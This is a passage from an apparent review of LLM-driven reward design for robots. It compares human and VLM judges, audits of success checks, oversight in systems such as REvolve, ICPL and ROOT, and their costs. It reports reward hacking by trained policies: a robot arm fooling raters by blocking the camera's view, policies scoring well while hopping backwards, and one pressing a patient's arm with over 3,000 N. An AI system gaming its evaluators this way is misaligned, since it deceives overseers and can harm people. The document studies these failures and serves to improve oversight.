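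Code judges that people wrote also contain errors, and there the evidence is good. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the success checks of 142 tasks in three robotics benchmarks:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what it requires. Separately, it reads the code and writes down what the check accepts.
2. Where the two differ, it predicts a situation that the check will get wrong.
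3. It builds the situation in the simulator and runs the original check.
4. A VLM that never sees the code looks at images from several cameras and decides whether the check was wrong.

Like a VLM, a program that checks whether a robot completed a task can miss a fault or apply the wrong standard. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects let a robot pass without completing the task, and 21 rejected a robot that had completed it. One check read the command to open the gripper instead of the position of the fingers, so it counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the robot still held it 21 cm above. Another rejected a stapler that was on its mat but turned by 5°, although the instruction didn't specify an angle.

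Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored recordings of 17 existing policies. At most 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed, and the ranking of the policies stayed the same. The effect on single tasks could be much larger. One policy's success rate at ringing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. A loop that writes reward code usually works on one task at a time, so a defect of this size could misdirect its whole search.

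Two people checked the audit. They confirmed all 61 defects and found no real defect in a sample of 50 cases that the VLM had dismissed. The VLM's task was easier than it would be in a reward loop, because the system aimed the cameras at the relevant objects and picked the decisive moments. A designer could run the same audit on a code judge before the search begins, though Song and colleagues tried it only on established benchmarks.

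### Other remedies and their tests

A language model can also derive numerical metrics from the task description, as LEARN-Opt does. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports results comparable to or better than Eureka's on tasks with known measures of success. It also reports that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. Using the model's own metrics to choose the best candidate from many runs risks the overrating described above.

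Using several judges has helped little so far. *FailBench* took a majority vote of its three strongest models and scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, at about three times the cost. If the models with the three highest scores (0.77, 0.75 and 0.69) made independent mistakes, a vote would reach about 0.83. Shared mistakes therefore remove most of the possible benefit. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote reached only 0.55.

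A single judge improved about as much when a model cropped the picture to the part needed to judge the outcome. In the same study, cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, so it won't necessarily help on every task.

To correct a wrong standard, Gumbsch and colleagues rewrite the judge's instructions before training. Their VLM often declared success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object it was supposed to place. They collect a few demonstrations, label the moments at which the task is complete, and have a second VLM revise the instructions up to 100 times to maximize

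TNR + 0.01·TPR

TNR is the share of incomplete moments that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of completed ones that it correctly accepts. TPR has a small weight because false successes do so much damage when a policy trains on the verdicts. But with this weighting, a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, while one that accepts every success and wrongly accepts only 2% of incomplete moments scores 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the process from different starting points and keep the best result.

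They report better policies than with other VLM reward models, both in simulation and on a real robot. For selecting reward code, TPR should probably have more weight, since a judge that rejects nearly everything can't rank candidates. The method also needs demonstrations. A few labelled clips of trotting and pacing animals might be enough for a trot, but that would be a new use of the method.

Returning to earlier code can undo a bad edit, but only if the mistake is noticed. A judge that mistakes a pace for a trot will have no reason to go back. The experiments with ROOT and RF-Agent suggest that keeping a history helps a search overall, but they don't show how often returning to old code corrected a judge's mistake. If a system stores the recordings along with the code, a designer who discovers the mistake can also have a better judge rank the old candidates again without retraining them.

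## How much human oversight remains, and what it costs

A judge that mistakes a pacing gait for a trot can misdirect a whole search while the logs look normal. Whether anyone notices depends on what people do once the loop is running. They may compare all the candidates, comment on one winner, or write the instruction and return only to see the final policy. They could also read the reward code, although none of the loops described so far includes this as a regular step.

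Some loops use neither people nor VLMs as judges. One is CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. CARD trains one candidate reward at a time and compiles feedback from training logs and from simulator readings of the highest- and lowest-scoring runs. Before training with a revised reward, it uses that reward to score stored runs and checks whether the successful ones earn more per step than the failed ones. If too few do, it skips the training and asks the language model for another revision. This saves computing but requires a success check, which a task such as considerate driving lacks.

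### What people do in each system

| System | Who selects | Who diagnoses | What people see during the search | Human judgements per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, by Hazra and colleagues | Ten raters per round | The same raters, with tick boxes | Pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds each | 1,400 comparisons |
| ICPL, by Yu and colleagues | One person | A language model, from component statistics | Six videos per round | 49 comparisons |
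| Text2Reward | Nobody (one candidate per round) | A person | Video and learning curve | 2 comments |
| Eureka with human comments | Nobody (one candidate per round) | A person | Video, and the code for at least one comment | 4 comments |
| Gran Turismo system, by Ma and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | A person | The winning car | 4 comments |
| Imitation from video, by Mahesheka and colleagues | Nobody (one candidate per round) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nothing, after supplying a clip to imitate | 0 |
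| *RDA* | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Nothing | 0 |
| *ROOT* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude | Nothing | 0 |
| CARD, by Sun and colleagues | Nobody (one candidate at a time) | A language model, from automatic feedback | Nothing | 0 |

The last column leaves out the work of setting up a loop. In the Gran Turismo study, for example, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting the game's variables before giving them to GPT-4o. People may also have looked at the behaviour even where the column shows zero. They compared some of ROOT's final videos with those of other methods, but only after the search had ended.

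Research comparisons tend to leave out human feedback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs different reward-writing methods under the same conditions. The paper lists twelve methods that revise rewards after training, and only one, Text2Reward, uses feedback from a person. For REvolve and the Gran Turismo system, BIRD uses the automatic variants. REvolve did best of the six published methods compared, but the benchmark's own score replaced its human raters, so the ranking is only weak evidence of how the versions with people would do.

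### Faults that a recording doesn't show

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of a policy that fooled the people judging it, who were comparing short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. More careful raters might not have helped, because the original clips contained too little information about depth.

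A VLM in the BIRD study also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People discovered this only when they looked at the clips, which the researchers then rendered again. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions, which would mislead any judge however good the video was.

Video can't show force, even from a better camera angle, so a light touch and a crushing one can look much the same. Assistax, one of BIRD's test suites, simulates robots that help patients. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The force data was available in the simulator, and a separate Assistax score for the patient's preferences was low.

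Two of the BIRD researchers rated how fully each policy completed its task and compared their ratings with the benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The two researchers' ratings correlated more closely with each other, at 0.83 across all tasks. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because two people watching the same clip can miss the same force.

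The low correlations alone don't show whether the people or the scores were wrong. On Assistax the video probably lacked information, but on HumanoidBench at least part of the problem was the score. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters, watching on video, found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The study had only two raters, but the flaw in the score doesn't depend on how many people watched.

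*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving a VLM judge the quantities it needs, such as velocity when the task is about speed. The researchers added simulator states to the judge's input in ERA-U, their improved version of RDA. ERA-U beat RDA, but it also included four other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the states helped. The same advice applies to human reviewers, since a force reading in the corner of the video would have revealed the crushing grip.

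A recording also can't show how a reward works in conditions that nobody recorded. Hazra and colleagues used REvolve's best driving reward to train new policies in a setting with more traffic. The new policies drove for an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not be at fault. Either way, the raters who had helped select that reward could not have foreseen the result from the videos they watched.

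### Rare faults and the number of recordings

Some faults are obvious on video but happen in only a few episodes. If a policy goes wrong in a share f of its episodes, the probability that n independent recordings all miss the fault is

(1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of episodes with the fault | Missed by 3 recordings | Missed by 5 recordings | Recordings needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
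| 20% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

RDA gives its judge three recordings of each candidate during the search. In the final evaluation, *RDA* uses five recordings per policy, and GPT-4.1 rates each four times. The repeated ratings reduce noise in the judge's scores, but they cover only five episodes. Even a policy that fails in 45% of its episodes has a 5% chance of producing five recordings with no failures.

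The formula assumes that the viewer always notices the fault. If viewers notice it four times in five, a fault in 5% of episodes takes 74 recordings to catch instead of 59. The recordings must also be independent, so repeated recordings from the same starting position don't count. In REvolve, 1,400 comparisons of two videos each are spread over 112 candidates, so each candidate appears in 25 comparisons on average. If all 25 use the same clip, the raters have seen only one episode of that candidate.

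Watching 59 recordings of 35 seconds each takes about 34 minutes. That is reasonable for the final policy but not for every candidate, since a round of 16 would take more than nine hours. When the simulator measures the relevant quantity, a program can do most of the screening. For example, it could run 3,000 episodes of the itch-scratching policy, log the largest force in each and show a person the ten worst, though someone would first have to think of checking force.

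### What reading the code adds

The reward formula is the same in every episode, so a reader can find some faults in it without looking at any episodes. For example, if a reward for scratching an itch has no term for contact force, a reader can see before anyone trains a policy that it doesn't discourage the robot from pressing too hard. Hazra and colleagues argue that readable rewards are better suited than learned models of human preferences to safety-critical uses such as driving. That is plausible, but their experiments measure how well the policies perform and don't test whether people can find faults in the code.

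The most direct evidence on how well people judge reward code by reading it comes from Muslimani and colleagues' grid-world study. Practitioners who saw only the code of two rewards correctly predicted which would train the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a poor result for specialists with a simple task, but making that prediction is harder than noticing that a term is missing or has the wrong sign.

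People can publish and describe a reward without noticing an obvious error in it. Yu and colleagues write that the humanoid reward with the reversed penalties discourages excessive force, extreme joint angles and large actions. This description matches the component names and code comments, but not the formula. This is a single case, and the researchers were illustrating how a volunteer's choices guided the search, not auditing the reward.

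Running the function with a low and then a high value for the force would have exposed the error, because the total goes up when it should go down. Anyone can see this without having to follow the formula.

People reading reward code can also see a mistake where there is none. Another of ICPL's printed rewards, for a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, contains a term that peaks at 5 m/s and so seems to discourage running faster. But the reward also contains a speed term that grows exponentially. With the weights in the first version, the two terms together give 0.75 at 5 m/s and about 1.51 at 6 m/s, so running faster still increases the reward. A reader has to do this calculation to rule out a problem.

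A generated reward's resemblance to an expert's is also an unreliable guide to how well the policy will perform. Ma and colleagues measured how closely each generated racing reward correlated with the one used to train GT Sophy, and compared this with the finishing position of the resulting car. The correlation was only −0.18, meaning that cars trained on more similar rewards tended to finish slightly better. Reading a reward works best for specific questions, such as which variables it uses and whether each term moves in the right direction. It is much less useful for predicting whether the weights will produce good behaviour, and it can't replace watching the policy, since one reward can produce both a trotting robot and a dragging one.

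### Hours of viewing and hours of computing

REvolve requires the most human effort of these systems. Hazra and colleagues gave each of ten raters 20 pairs of videos per round. For the driving task, at about 70 seconds a pair, this adds up to about 3.9 hours of viewing per round across all raters.

| | One round | Seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 200 | 1,400 |
| Total viewing time | 3.9 hours | 27 hours |
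| Viewing time per rater | 23 minutes | 2.7 hours, if the same ten return |
| Training time on 16 A100 GPUs | 50 hours | 350 hours |
| GPU-hours | 800 | 5,600 |

The viewing time is for raters who watch the two videos one after the other and answer immediately. Playing the videos side by side would halve it, and the time spent ticking the boxes would add to it.

Computing accounts for most of the cost. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and an hour of a rater's time costs $20, seven rounds cost $11,200 for computing and about $540 for viewing. Halving the number of comparisons would therefore save only about 2% of the total. Each comparison corresponds to four GPU-hours of training, so it makes little sense to train candidates for days and then judge them hastily.

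A round of 16 candidates has 120 pairs, which would take one person two hours and 20 minutes to compare. REvolve's 200 comparisons could cover all of them, but the raters also compare candidates from different rounds. The 112 candidates in a full run form 6,216 pairs, so even 1,400 comparisons cover less than a quarter of them.

Fewer rounds would reduce both human effort and computation. Hazra and colleagues report that improvement levelled off by the fifth round. Stopping there would have saved 400 comparisons, nearly eight hours of viewing and 1,600 GPU-hours. BIRD also reports diminishing returns from later rounds, probably because later revisions mostly adjust weights.

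The Gran Turismo system needs much less human time. A person watches one complete race in each of the four rounds, which takes between 40 minutes and two hours in total. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each car in the search trains for a fifth as long, or about two days, so the 20 cars in a run need about 960 GPU-hours. The final car needs another 240 GPU-hours.

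*ROOT* requires no human time during the search but sends more requests to language models and VLMs than the other methods that write reward code. On the two tasks where its developers compared training compute, *ROOT* used less than Eureka. CARD used much less than *ROOT*, but its policies matched the instructions less well.

### Human answers for a separate preference model

Hazra et al. and Yu et al. both say their systems need far fewer human answers than preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on people's choices and uses its output as the reward.

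Hazra and colleagues support the claim in an appendix on costs. They reason that a network trained to predict which of two policies people prefer would have to take video as input, and would therefore need a huge amount of data. For comparison, they cite a video classifier trained on 650,000 clips. But that classifier learned to recognise many kinds of human action, which is a different task. The preference network may not need video, because it can learn from the simulator's variables while people watch the clips.

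*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is a better reference. Raters compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 answers per game, it did well on some Atari games and poorly on others.

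| Method | Human answers | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, robotics tasks | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes |
| Preference model, Atari games | 5,500 | About 5 hours |
| REvolve, driving | 1,400 | 27 hours |
| ICPL | 49 | 18 to 57 minutes |
| Preference models compared with ICPL | Up to 15,000, simulated | 13 to 21 hours, if people had answered |

REvolve therefore used twice as many answers as the robotics experiments, but more than 25 times as much human time, because its videos are much longer. Driving from camera images is a harder problem, and a preference model for it might need far more than 5,500 answers. But Hazra and colleagues didn't train one, so their claim about data is untested.

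The claim for ICPL has better support, because Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the same tasks. They conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer answers. The time saved is harder to estimate, since an answer about a whole video takes longer than one about a short clip. The estimate in the table assumes ICPL's videos last 35 seconds. Watching all 30 once then takes about 18 minutes, and watching both videos for each of the 49 comparisons takes about 57 minutes. Compared with 15,000 answers at four seconds each, ICPL reduces the number of answers about 300-fold and the viewing time about 20- to 60-fold.

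ICPL saves human time but not computing time. Yu and colleagues report that its training took 16.4 hours in total. With 1,500 answers, the three preference-model methods took 2.2, 12.5 and 16.6 hours.

Preference models and reward code also give people different opportunities to catch mistakes. People can't read a preference model's neural network as they would a formula, but they keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the feedback at the start, some agents behaved strangely. One that played Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. In REvolve and ICPL, people see only policies that have finished training, so a problem like this can go unnoticed for a whole round.

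### Waiting, expertise and fatigue

Most of these systems require little human time, but they split it into sessions separated by long waits. REvolve's raters work for about 23 minutes every two days for two weeks. Yu and colleagues report waits of several hours between rounds, so a single experiment took two to three days, and each volunteer completed five experiments. They list the waiting as a limitation and suggest training one agent continuously while the reward changes.

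OpenAI reports that a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by giving about 900 answers in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a backflip reward by hand took the researchers two hours and gave a less elegant result. Learning from human feedback depends on answers arriving steadily, though. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress on one of their robotics tasks to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

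Long gaps between sessions may also change people's standards. A rater who gave a clumsy car seven out of ten in the first round might give it three after seeing better ones. Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings partly because a choice between two cars doesn't depend on remembering a scale.

The systems also require different kinds of expertise. Choosing between videos takes no technical background, although ICPL's seven volunteers were all university students. Writing useful comments may require more knowledge, and adding a missing variable requires an engineer. Researchers can give raters some knowledge through instructions. Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer clips in which a simulated ant was standing upright, and the resulting policy did better than one trained on simulated answers based on the true reward.

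There is little evidence on fatigue. REvolve's sessions are short, but one person comparing all pairs in a round of 16 would watch similar videos for more than two hours and would probably become less careful. Christiano and colleagues allow for inattention by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the difference is obvious. This figure is a modelling assumption, so it doesn't show how often tired people make mistakes.

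### Savings that remove a check

Stopping after five rounds, or rejecting a reward that ranks failed runs above successful ones, saves computation without removing human oversight. Letting a VLM select the candidate reduces that oversight, because people then see only the winner. In the Gran Turismo system, nobody has to look at the four losing cars in each round, so a person can't tell whether GPT-4.1 rejected a better one. Skipping the losers also saves little time, since GPT-4.1 receives at most the first three minutes of each car's race, and a person could watch that much of all 20 cars in an hour. Watching one randomly chosen loser per round would take 12 minutes over the whole run and could reveal whether GPT-4.1 consistently selects the wrong kind of driving.

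Also replacing the human comments with a model's saves perhaps two hours of human time per run, but in this study it increased the computing needed for each valid agent. A search and one final car take about 1,200 GPU-hours. All ten runs with human comments produced a valid agent, compared with three of ten with a model's comments, so each valid agent took about 1,200 GPU-hours with human comments and 4,000 with the model's. A newer model with better instructions might narrow the gap.

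The version that trained one car per round with human comments used the least compute per valid agent. Each run took about 430 GPU-hours, and eight of the ten agents were valid, which comes to about 540 GPU-hours per valid agent. The full system's best cars raced better, but a designer who only needs a car that stays within the limits might do well to train fewer candidates and keep the human comments.

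In RDA and ROOT, people write only the instruction, so they can't catch a judge that applies the wrong standard until the search is over. If the final robot paces instead of trotting, the designer has to correct the judge and may have to rerun the search. Watching the first round's winner would take a few minutes and could expose the mistake before most of the training begins.
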